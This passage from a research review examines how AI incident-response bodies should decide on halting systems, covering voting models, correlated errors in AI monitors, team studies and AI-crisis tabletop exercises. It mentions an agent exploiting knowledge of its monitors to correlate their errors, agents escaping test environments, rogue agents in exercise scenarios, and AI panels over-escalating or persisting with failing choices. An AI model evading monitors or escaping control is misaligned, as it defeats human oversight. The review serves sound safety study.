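Most real bodies combine these forms. Suppose a company and a government office each provide two reviewers, and a halt goes ahead if both reviewers from either organisation vote for it. This rule catches 87% of real incidents and halts 2% of harmless events. Requiring at least one vote from each organisation instead catches 92% of real incidents and halts 3.6% of harmless events.

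A single chain of four sign-offs, with the same four people, would catch only 41% of real incidents. Splitting a long chain into parallel shorter ones therefore helps a great deal. Sah and Stiglitz find that this holds generally when costs depend only on the number of managers. They also show that repeated layers of serial and parallel review can bring errors arbitrarily close to zero, limited only by the cost of so many reviews.

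Christensen and Knudsen (2010), in *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, extend the theory to the full range of structures between a pure hierarchy and a pure polyarchy. They prove which arrangement of a given number of people is most reliable, and show how reliability changes as the organisation adds members. They apply the method to a bank and suggest that it also suits purchasing departments and military intelligence. A response body could use it to map its actual approval routes and calculate which errors they produce, if it knew roughly how often its reviewers were wrong.

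In the simplest case, four reviewers are equally good and independent, so only the number of alarms matters, not who raises them. Mixed structures then don't beat a well-chosen vote on errors. For instance, a rule requiring two alarms out of four catches 97% of real incidents and halts 5% of harmless events. The advantage of the company-and-government arrangement is practical, since two people in one building can agree without having to reach the other two.

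Serial approval also takes less of the second reviewer's time, which helps explain why it is so common. If both reviewers must sign off, the second sees only the 135 signals in 1,000 that the first flags, whereas under an either-of-two rule the second sees the other 865. A company whose monitors produce thousands of odd signals a day may not have enough experts to review that many, even if the either-of-two rule gives a lower loss under the formula.

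### When a quick decision beats an accurate one

In the model so far, a late halt is as good as a prompt one. Sah and Stiglitz briefly consider delay and find that serial approval is the slowest structure, because reviewers take turns and every level must approve. A committee whose members all vote at once is the fastest.

The committee loses that advantage if its members need to talk. If each of five members needs ten minutes to explain what they know, a shared call takes 50 minutes, while one-to-one briefings held one after another take 200.

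The loss formula can include this. Suppose a single officer acts at once, while a majority of three needs time to decide. Let *δ* be the share of an incident's full damage that happens while the committee is deciding. The committee catches 44.8 of the 50 real incidents, and each costs δR because of the delay. The expected losses are now:

- single officer: 10R + 95
- majority of three: 5.2R + 26.6 + 44.8δR

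The single officer does better than the committee when δ, the share of the damage that the committee lets happen, is more than about 0.107 + 1.53/R, where R is how many times worse a missed incident is than a false alarm. This threshold is 26% when a missed incident is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 12% when it is 100 times as bad.

If damage builds up evenly over an hour, 12% of that time is about seven minutes, barely enough to get three people on a call. If it builds up over a month, the committee has nearly four days. So a single officer suits an agent that is moving through a network, and a committee suits a worrying pattern in a long training run.

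A body can also avoid much of the choice by making the first halt short. Suppose any one of three reviewers can stop a system at once, but the halt ends after an hour unless a second reviewer agrees. This causes about 236 extra short halts per 1,000 signals. If a short halt does a tenth as much harm as a full false alarm, together they do as much harm as about 24 full false alarms. The rule is then worthwhile if waiting for the committee would have done more harm per incident caught than about half a false alarm. When R is 100 and the damage takes an hour, waiting would do that much harm in about 20 seconds. Rosenbacke and colleagues' short emergency stop is a version of this idea, which works best where a brief stop does little harm.

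Sáenz-Royo, Salas-Fumás and Lozano-Rojo, in *Authority and Consensus in Group Decision Making with Fallible Individuals*, simulate a similar trade-off in a group of 13. Under central authority, one person decides in a single step, while under consensus, members meet in pairs and can change their minds until everyone agrees. Authority does better when decision time matters; otherwise consensus does.

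They also look at chains in which anyone can reject a proposal but only the top person can adopt it. In their tree-shaped network, with one person at the top, three in the middle and nine at the bottom, a proposal needs an average of 2.6 steps to win approval. The reviewers from the earlier example would catch only 56% of real incidents in this tree, so such a chain is slower than a lone commander and misses more incidents.

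Their results transfer only partly to AI incidents. The simulated groups choose investments, and a slow group continues as before and gets its profits later. An AI incident can get worse while people deliberate, so the simulation probably understates the case for speed. But an incident also often gets clearer with time, whereas slower groups in the simulation learn no new facts.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

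The least realistic assumption in these calculations is that reviewers make errors independently. Reviewers who read the same faulty log will tend to make the same errors, and so will reviewers who hear their boss's opinion before giving their own.

In a simple example, the reviewers share one opinion, right or wrong, on half of all signals and judge the rest independently.

| Rule | Independent | Shared opinion half the time | Always a shared opinion |
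|---|---|---|---|
| Two sign-offs | 64% / 1% | 72% / 5.5% | 80% / 10% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% / 2.8% | 84.8% / 6.4% | 80% / 10% |
| Either of two | 96% / 19% | 88% / 14.5% | 80% / 10% |

The first figure in each pair is the share of real incidents caught, and the second is the share of harmless events halted. When reviewers tend to share opinions, requiring two sign-offs protects less against false alarms, and letting either of two reviewers call a halt protects less against misses. If reviewers always agree, three of them perform no better than one.

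This matters even more for AI reviewers, which companies already rely on to monitor models during testing. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (July 2026), Li and Hai measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Across four tasks, 28 models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code, and answers to questions that people often get wrong.

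Asking one model several times barely helped, because its errors were almost perfectly correlated. Errors from openly available models in different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Li and Hai found no clear evidence that mixing families reduced shared errors, so buying monitors from several companies may provide less protection than it seems.

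They also calculate the best that a majority of such models can do. In their model, each agent's judgement combines a component that all agents share with one of its own. Adding agents averages out the individual components but leaves the shared one. If each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation is *ρ*, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−0.84 / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.84 is the value at which it reaches 80%. With ρ at 0.6, the error rate is about 14%, compared with 20% for one agent. Across most of the correlations that Li and Hai measured between openly available models from different families, between 21% and 90% of a single agent's errors would remain. Sah and Stiglitz's near-perfect organisation is therefore out of reach for reviewers like these, however much anyone spends.

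Real votes showed the same limit. Going from 3 models to 25 reduced the combined loss from both kinds of error in three tasks (from 0.53 to 0.46 in code review, for example), but slightly increased it in mathematics.

Choosing the right number of required votes helped more. Thresholds that accounted for correlations and for how bad each type of error is reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. More than four-fifths of that improvement came from weighing the errors, and the rest from modelling the correlations. A response body that can't measure correlations can therefore still get most of the benefit by deciding how bad a missed incident is.

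Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval by nine agents can be weaker evidence than approval by eight of the nine. This can happen when agents are more likely to err together on bad cases than on good ones, because all nine may have been deceived in the same way. This effect would matter most when a company asks a panel of AI reviewers whether a contained agent is safe to restart.

For the main results, the models gave one-word verdicts on short test items without reasoning first. When the models could reason, error correlations tended to fall among the openly available models but showed no clear change among the eight commercial ones. The study included no live incidents and no AI agents trying to hide what they had done. An agent that knew how its monitors worked could presumably make their errors more correlated.

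Mixing people and AI may work better than adding more of either. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule in which a person and an AI system decide separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. On six existing sets of decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake videos and geopolitical forecasts, the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people. It also reduced the cost of human judgements by 28% to 44%.

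In the worked example, this rule has the same error rates as a majority vote of three if the AI system is as accurate as a person, but the second person looks at only 187 signals in 1,000. The benefit shrinks if the person and the AI system make the same mistakes. A duty officer should therefore record a view before seeing the monitor's result, which takes a few seconds and keeps the two judgements separate.

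Appointments can also create shared weaknesses. Sah and Stiglitz compare an organisation in which the top person chooses both their own successor and their subordinate's with one in which each person chooses their own successor. In the first, the two people are more often both competent or both incompetent. If average performance is the same, a cautious society should prefer the second, because at least one competent person is more likely to be present in an emergency.

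### What the models leave out

The basic calculations assume that reviewers behave the same way under every rule. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) recognised that the structure also affects the errors individuals make. A reviewer who knows that one vote will stop a system may become more careful about raising the alarm. Suppose each of two reviewers becomes cautious enough to catch 70% of real incidents and flag 5% of harmless events. The either-of-two rule then catches 91% of real incidents and halts the system for about 10% of harmless events, which is fewer unnecessary halts than the first table suggests.

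Reviewers may also stop trying. *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation* (Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien) reports a laboratory experiment in which people put in less effort when they clearly understood how they could exploit the structure. If the second of two reviewers signs whatever the first one flags, the form still has two signatures, but the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 10%, the same as with one reviewer.

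Reviewers may also disagree because their incentives differ. The models give everyone the same R, but a company pays for a halt immediately and may bear only part of the damage from a missed incident, whereas an official pays nothing for the halt and may lose their job over the miss. Each could follow the formula and still reach a different answer, and no voting rule can settle whose losses should count. *Human Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making* (1992) adds conflicting interests to models of hierarchy and polyarchy, but a regulator would still have to identify the interests in each case.

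The models also leave out learning. They keep reviewers' error rates fixed, but real reviewers can improve if they find out when they were wrong. Reviewers will usually hear about false alarms, because customers complain when a system stops, but they may never hear about a missed incident that did no visible harm, such as an agent that left its test environment and came back. A body that learns only from complaints will gradually raise its threshold, and its record will seem to improve while it misses more incidents.

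If a committee votes in secret, nobody can tell who let an incident through, so its lower error rate comes with less accountability. Publishing every vote encourages the defensive decisions that Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about. A reviewer who expects to be punished only for missed incidents will flag nearly everything, so a halt is almost no evidence that an incident is real.

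## Experiments and team studies: hierarchy under threat and time pressure

People behave differently when they are frightened, rushed or outranked, but the voting models use a fixed error rate for reviewers. Researchers have studied how groups reorganize under pressure and, separately, which arrangements get better results. The distinction matters because a group may hand every decision to its leader in a crisis and do worse as a result.

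### Does threat push decisions to the top?

In the best-known account, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that when the vital interests of a person, group or organisation are threatened, people take in less information through fewer channels, and control moves to fewer people, higher up. Both effects push the group towards the response it has practised most. If an AI company's own agent were causing trouble, the company might therefore search for an outside hacker, because its security team knows how to do that.

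Staw and colleagues based this argument on a review of earlier research. They didn't think rigidity was always bad, as Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out. A practised response is fast and often correct. According to another review, *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, habits often fail when the threat is large, new and unforeseen. The worst AI incidents will probably fit that description for some years. DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still call on researchers to clarify which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions, so the hypothesis is more useful for warning that rigidity may occur than for predicting when it will.

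Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin challenged the part about control in a 1993 article, reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008). They accepted that presidents and ministers often decide with a few close advisers. But much of the evidence came from international crises, where researchers had mostly studied the people at the top. In riots, fires and accidents, 't Hart and colleagues found seven other patterns.

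In the Apollo 13 emergency, for example, NASA's flight managers still hoped for a Moon landing after an explosion on board, while the astronauts, who had felt the jolt, took the damage more seriously. Ground control gradually gave up some of its authority and worked out the return with the astronauts. Governments sometimes plan such delegation. American presidents since Eisenhower have authorised some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if an enemy strike disabled Washington. In the other five patterns, agencies bargain with one another, leaders leave decisions unmade, officials freeze, people on the scene act without permission, or an agency insists that the crisis is someone else's job.

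The 1985 Heysel stadium disaster in Brussels shows how a strict hierarchy can keep people at the bottom from acting. Before a football final, English fans attacked Italian fans, and the resulting panic killed 39 people. Police officers in that part of the stadium saw the danger as the confrontation grew over 25 minutes. They had no specific orders, couldn't reach their commander, and weren't allowed to contact anyone higher. An engineer on night duty would be in a similar position if only one executive could halt an AI agent and that executive couldn't be reached.

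Local improvisation can fail too. Operators improvised at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Bhopal chemical plant without reducing the danger. 't Hart and colleagues therefore expected the pattern to depend on how much time people think they have, how the organisation normally works, and whether the decision-makers are at the top or on the scene:

| Time pressure | Normal structure | At the top | On the scene |
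|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strict hierarchy | Further centralisation | Paralysis |
| High | Flexible | Informal delegation, or avoiding responsibility | Improvisation driven by events |
| Low | Strict hierarchy | Centralisation, with rivalry between agencies | Set procedures, with rivalry between agencies |
| Low | Flexible | Formal delegation, with rivalry between agencies | Varied local approaches, with rivalry between agencies |

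These hypotheses come from cases chosen to illustrate alternatives to centralisation, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs. Still, the expected rivalry is a problem for multi-stakeholder bodies. Agencies put their differences aside when they have only minutes or hours, and start bargaining again when the urgency fades. A shared body might then cooperate worst in a slow incident, such as a worrying pattern in a long training run, where it should have the greatest advantage over a single officer.

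### Do leaders under stress stop listening?

If stress centralises authority in a small team, juniors should defer more and leaders should listen less. Driskell and Salas (1991) tested both predictions in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, using 78 male trainees at a US Navy technical school.

Each trainee worked with a partner he saw on a television screen. The partner was really a recording of either a lieutenant, who outranked the trainee, or a seaman, whom the trainee outranked. On each of 25 slides, the trainee chose which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw the partner's choice and then gave a final answer. The researchers made the partner disagree most of the time. They told half of the experimental groups that some tear gas would enter the room during the task, though none did, and that only the trainee's own final score would count for the team.

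| Trainee's position | Kept own answer, no stress | Kept own answer, stress |
|---|---|---|
| Junior to partner | 57.0% | 41.1% |
| Senior to partner | 73.3% | 59.5% |

Stress made juniors more deferential, as the centralisation thesis predicts, but it also made seniors more willing to accept a junior's answer, by almost as much. Based on the published test results, stress accounts for about a fifth of the variation that rank doesn't explain, which is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology.

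The experiment can't show whether listening to the partner helped, because the slides had no right answer. The researchers chose patterns on which people split about evenly. They also changed two things at once, the threat of tear gas and the trainee's personal responsibility for the score. A trainee may have accepted the partner's answer because it seemed useful, or because sharing the decision also meant sharing the blame. Driskell and Salas consider both explanations.

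Uncertainty could affect groups separately from threat, a distinction Argote, Turner and Fichman made in a 1989 study of how both affect a group's structure and performance. Driskell and Salas's experiment shows only the effect of added stress, because its slides were equally ambiguous in every condition. An AI incident would bring threat and uncertainty at the same time.

The juniors' deference is the more worrying part of the result. Driskell and Salas describe an earlier flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer didn't take over. Teaching juniors to be more assertive may not be enough, since in one study senior members reacted with considerable hostility to juniors who had been trained this way. Driskell and Salas recommend training both ranks together. By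 the same logic, a company that gives its engineers the power to halt a system should also prepare its executives to accept a halt they dislike.

Expertise can override rank, at least in a small group. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports an experiment with 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member without power. Members were more likely to name the expert as the most influential person when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. The teams tended to choose correctly in either case. This is encouraging, but it depends on the team's ability to recognise competence, which would be much harder for a minister who hears two laboratories disagree about a new model.

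### Which arrangement works better?

Research on how a group's structure affects its results goes back to Leavitt (1949), *Some effects of certain communication patterns upon group performance*, an MIT doctoral thesis that led to a much-cited article in 1951. Leavitt put the five undergraduates in each group in separate compartments and let them pass notes through slots. He blocked some slots to arrange each group as a circle, a chain, a Y or a wheel, in which every note had to pass through one person at the hub. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each group solved 15 similar problems.

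The wheel groups needed few messages and were well organised. The circle groups sent many messages, worked erratically and had no leader, but their members were more satisfied. The chain and the Y usually fell between them. These results support a central desk for routine coordination. However, the problems were simple enough for the person at the hub to hold all the information, and nobody was under threat. Later experiments by Marvin Shaw and others generally found that a central hub lost its advantage on complex problems, where the person at the hub could become overloaded.

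Leavitt and his colleagues had designed this kind of task to resemble work in real organisations. It also broadly resembles incident response, because members assemble scattered information, make a decision, and then issue orders based on it. Guetzkow and Simon studied the same problem in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955) and concluded that restrictions on who could write to whom mattered mainly because they made it easier or harder for the group to organise itself.

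A partly connected network may be the worst choice. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network for several days. When everyone could contact everyone, most groups kept sharing information among all members, and groups with a hub organised themselves around it. When each member could contact several others but not all, the group seemed completely disorganised. Many existing links between AI companies and governments look like this partly connected network, with some parties in direct contact and others dependent on second-hand reports. The comparison is loose, though, because officials can create a missing link with a phone call.

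Changing structures during an emergency may also be hard. Laboratory teams used to a decentralised structure have more trouble adapting to a centralised one than teams moving the other way. The newly centralised teams lose adaptability without gaining the efficiency that central control is supposed to bring. This weakens the case for any plan in which a shared body deliberates in normal times and hands everything to a commander when a crisis begins. Such a body would at least need regular practice under the commander.

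*Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. It found that hierarchy had a correlation of −0.08 with team performance and −0.11 with viability, meaning a team's capacity to keep working together.

These effects are small. If half of all teams are hierarchical, a correlation of −0.08 would mean that about 46% of hierarchical teams and 54% of flatter teams perform above the median. In studies that only measured a correlation, poor performance could also lead to hierarchy, because managers may impose a stricter hierarchy on a team that is already failing.

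The conditions that make hierarchy more harmful are more informative than the overall averages. Greer and colleagues traced the harm to conflict within teams, and found that hierarchy hurt performance more when membership was unstable, members had different skills, or ranks could change. An AI emergency group could easily meet all three conditions, with engineers, lawyers and officials joining at short notice and disputing who is in charge. Fixing the ranks in advance should help with the last. Hierarchy did better on ambiguous tasks, which favours command. The figures for such conditions are less certain than the overall averages, because a later correction to the coding of one study changed some of them.

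The average team in this research wasn't handling an emergency, but Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015) studied teams that were often in mortal danger. Their data covered 30,625 Himalayan climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 expeditions over about a century, according to INSEAD, one author's business school. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died.

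A likely explanation is that hierarchy helps a team carry out a plan but discourages people from questioning it. In a separate experiment, expert climbers from 27 countries expected hierarchy to improve coordination but reduce psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished. In an AI incident, a hierarchical team might shut down every copy of an agent sooner but take longer to hear from a junior analyst who thinks it is the wrong agent.

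The main weakness is that the researchers measured national culture, not how each expedition made decisions. Countries also differ in wealth, equipment and appetite for risk. The analysis controlled for environmental conditions, risk preferences and features of the expeditions and countries, but a study of historical records can't rule out every other cause. The best evidence for a group effect is that the pattern didn't appear in solo expeditions. If climbers from hierarchical countries were just bolder, it should have appeared there too, although having fewer solo climbs would make an effect harder to detect.

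### Adding AI to the group

A multi-stakeholder body depends on its members pooling what they know, and people are bad at this even when they have no reason to hide anything. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Everyone knew four facts about each candidate, and each member privately knew two more. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to combine them to find the right one.

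In some groups, a large language model (LLM) acted as a facilitator. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members, and argued against a choice when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It did not have the facts about the candidates. It wrote privately to each member in one condition and to the whole group in another.

| Condition | Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate | Private facts revealed about that candidate, out of six |
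|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 1.7 |
| Private facilitator | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 1.9 |
| Group facilitator | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 2.3 |

The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with either kind of facilitator as without one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true benefit could be slight or very large. Some of the gain may have come from more agreement rather than better judgement. A group succeeded only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous, counting both right and wrong choices.

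The most useful result for a response body is probably that groups without help revealed less than a third of the private facts that mattered, although members would earn a bonus only if they all chose correctly. Companies that fear lawsuits or competitors would presumably reveal less. A facilitator could help with facts that people forget to mention, but not with those they want to conceal. The experiment included no boss, threat or tight deadline, so it can't show whether the groups would have done better under command.

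*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) compared joint decisions with decisions by one party, using AI agents instead of people. It studied the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what one has already spent. In the scenario, an imaginary company had put money into one of its two divisions, and that division then did badly. Two copies of OpenAI's o4-mini model exchanged three rounds of messages about how to divide further investment.

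When the researchers told the agents that they were peers who would decide jointly, the agents persisted with the failing choice in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%). When one agent decided alone and the other only advised, this happened in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%). The paper also reports average investments that are inconsistent with each other, but its main statistical test agrees with these counts.

The same model also did well with no partner, so this result supports a sole decision-maker less strongly than it seems to. In a separate experiment, it put an average of only $4.65 million out of $20 million into a failing division that it had chosen earlier. The two experiments measured slightly different things, so they aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the conversation between the agents may have caused much of the damage, and giving one of them the final say may have reduced it only partly.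 A company that uses AI agents to decide whether to continue an expensive and worrying training run should therefore not assume that a second agent will correct the first.

AI panels can also be too cautious. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested eight models on 2,400 cases based on real reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management. In each case, a model had to comply with a request, refuse it, or escalate it to a higher authority. A single agent escalated 3.8% of the cases it should have settled itself. When three specialist agents advised the agent making the final decision, that figure rose to 28.3%, and average accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.5%.

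Part of this increase comes from the design, because the specialists looked for broken rules, hidden harm and a need for oversight, and no agent was assigned to argue that a request was fine. But a company could easily build its monitors the same way and send its duty officer too many unnecessary referrals. The panels were also easier to sway. Sheshanarayana and Magar wrote four versions of each scenario, including one that stressed urgency and one that invoked authority. On average, single agents gave the same answer to all four versions in 84% of scenarios, compared with 73% for panels.

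Both agent experiments used models that newer ones have overtaken. Barkett and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of decision, while Sheshanarayana and Magar ran each arrangement once per model. The exact percentages will probably not carry over to current models, but a company should check whether the same problems occur.

### From small teams to ministries and companies

Driskell and Salas suggest how their result could fit with centralisation in large organisations. The leader of a small team has nobody else to ask, so it makes sense to listen to every member. The head of a ministry has more sources than they have time to consult, and may turn to a few trusted advisers. They didn't test whether size has this effect. If it does, the leader of a company's duty team could listen more to its members during an incident while decision-making in the company as a whole became more centralised.

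Laboratory volunteers also have few interests to protect. The Navy trainees had no product to sell, and the strangers in the chat would never have to work together again. Members of a real response body would bring old quarrels and legal advice, and some would lose a lot of money from a halt. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well multi-stakeholder bodies would perform. But members who have worked together for years may know whom to trust and what to ask, which strangers can't learn in a few minutes of chat.

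A tear-gas drill is also over quickly, whereas an AI incident could keep the same people at work for weeks. The experiments provide little evidence about exhaustion, staff handovers or leaders who become more stubborn after defending a decision in public.

For these reasons, the mechanisms in these studies apply better to AI incident response than the measured rates do. An engineer may hesitate to contradict a minister for much the same reason that a first officer hesitates to take the controls from a captain, but engineers won't necessarily give way at the rate the Navy trainees did.

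Experiments with AI agents are poor evidence about officials, because the agents have no careers to protect and the only pressure on them is the wording of a prompt. They are much better evidence about AI monitors, which companies already use. A company can test its own monitors on past incidents and harmless events, first as a panel of equals and then with one decision-maker, and compare how many of each the two arrangements stop.

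## Exercises, simulations and desk tests of AI crises

Exercises come closer to a real emergency than most laboratory tasks do, because many of the players are officials and experts who might have to handle one. Governments and research organisations have run dozens of tabletop exercises about AI, in which players learn of the crisis in stages. Researchers have also had AI models play out international crises, and have run desk tests, in which they check written rules or government capabilities against a list of incidents.

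Exercises, simulations and desk tests are better at finding gaps than at measuring performance, because a player can announce a shutdown in one sentence without having to find out whom to call or whether the switch works.

### Tabletop exercises

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) give one of the most detailed public accounts of an AI crisis exercise in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They ran the same scenario four times for RAND, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs, and the last run was the only one in which every player was a current or former official.

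In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled, which had spread around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

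In the first turn, the players struggled most with deciding whom to blame. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, which they could hardly seek while preparing for a conflict with China. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

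The players also wanted to shut down dangerous machines without shutting down everything. They didn't know which systems were most exposed, or whether the government could switch them off. Private companies own and operate many of these systems, and some come from abroad. In one run, players pointed out that the AI agents would probably also have compromised the communications needed to coordinate a response. Players across the exercises wanted a detailed plan and thought the United States had not prepared one.

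The imaginary committee lacked information and depended on companies to carry out a shutdown. These problems limited it more than any lack of authority, because it sat near the top of a chain of command and could recommend almost anything to the president. More legal power would have helped only partly. Deterrence would have been even harder to use, since a government can't punish an attacker it can't identify and has no obvious way to threaten a rogue agent.

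Officials in Europe had trouble with an earlier step. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

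Without agreed escalation thresholds, the players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They also relied on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, which would have been awkward for an official with the power to halt a model. Once the crisis had started, negotiations over international cooperation were too slow to help.

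Both results support agreeing on thresholds and contacts before a crisis, which a shared body could do. They are weaker evidence about who should make decisions during one, because the European players also acted as a cabinet and no group played through the crisis under another arrangement.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April 2025 exercise, held alongside a conference in Washington, about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Players represented bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and some played China. They started with ambiguous intelligence, then learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

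Teams struggled to verify the intelligence and to choose a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The institute's account doesn't give the number of players, the time limits or the teams' decisions, so readers can't tell whether one team did better than another.

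Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the US government held an exercise with companies in June 2024, hosted by CISA's joint cyber defence group at a Microsoft office in Virginia. Of these exercises, it most closely resembles a multi-stakeholder body. CISA didn't disclose the scenario, which is standard practice for such exercises. Secrecy may help companies speak openly about their weaknesses, but it also stops outsiders from learning from the result or checking whether anyone fixed the problems.

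### Has any exercise compared the designs?

None of these exercises appears to have varied the command structure. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their scenario between runs but kept the same committee. They plan to give some future groups better tools, such as a way to trace an attack quickly or a prepared response plan to criticise. That would show whether the tools help a committee, but it would not test whether a different kind of body would respond better.

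RAND has run enough exercises to make a comparison feasible. Girven, a member of its team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour run. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion AGI project and an American company says it already has AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers another series, which produced proposals such as better biological surveillance and early warning.

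If RAND gave 52 groups the same scenario, half could play a committee with the power to order a halt, and half a shared body in which each company controlled its own systems. Observers would record when each group recognised the incident, when it first contained anything, and whether it could explain its decisions afterwards. With 26 groups of each type, the experiment would probably detect a large difference in speed but could easily miss a small one.

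Such an experiment should also include false alarms. In RAND's format, the second turn usually makes the crisis worse, so a player who wanted drastic action early will tend to look wise. If the mysterious attack sometimes turned out to be a faulty software update, observers could see which groups shut down a power grid unnecessarily. The players would also need to be unaware that the exercise was about AI, because people who sign up for a "Day After AGI" exercise will probably suspect a rogue agent much sooner than a duty officer would on an ordinary night.

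### When AI models play the crisis

Researchers have begun to replace the players in crisis exercises with AI models, partly because human exercises are expensive. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

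In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal, which could be a bluff, and a private action. The models chose from 30 actions, described without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

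Threats rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, and after only 18% of those that went as far as using tactical nuclear weapons. More often they escalated in return. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would act.

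The 25% doesn't prove on its own that threats backfire. The 268 moves include actual nuclear strikes as well as threats, and the figure would be more informative if compared with how often opponents backed down after conventional moves. Every game also ended with a winner, so a model that conceded risked losing, and deterrence works better when the threatened side has something to gain by complying.

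Deadlines changed the results dramatically, as the models' records against one another show:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents came to ignore it, but under a deadline it typically escalated beyond threatening all-out nuclear strikes. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change.

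These games are weak evidence about governments, mainly because a single model stood in for each state. It had no generals, lawyers, allies or rival ministries to persuade, so the study can't compare command by one person with decisions by a committee. The instructions also steered the models by describing one leader as unpredictable and, in some scenarios, warning that an opportunity might not come again.

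In 95% of the games between the models, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, whereas no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in the Cuban Missile Crisis, but also that 80 years may be too short to show how strong human restraint is. In either case, the way these models act in a crisis isn't a reliable guide to how people would act.

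The study is more useful to an organisation that wants an AI model to advise its crisis team. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but the organisation should test any replacement both with and without a deadline. A model that seems cautious without a deadline might recommend something drastic when told that ten minutes remain.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with people. Groups of MBA students at American universities had played four simulations: a crisis in the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan, a dispute in the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation. In each round, it chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from three to six options. Six models then received the same briefings and options.

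| Model | Same choice as students, first round | Same choice as students, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
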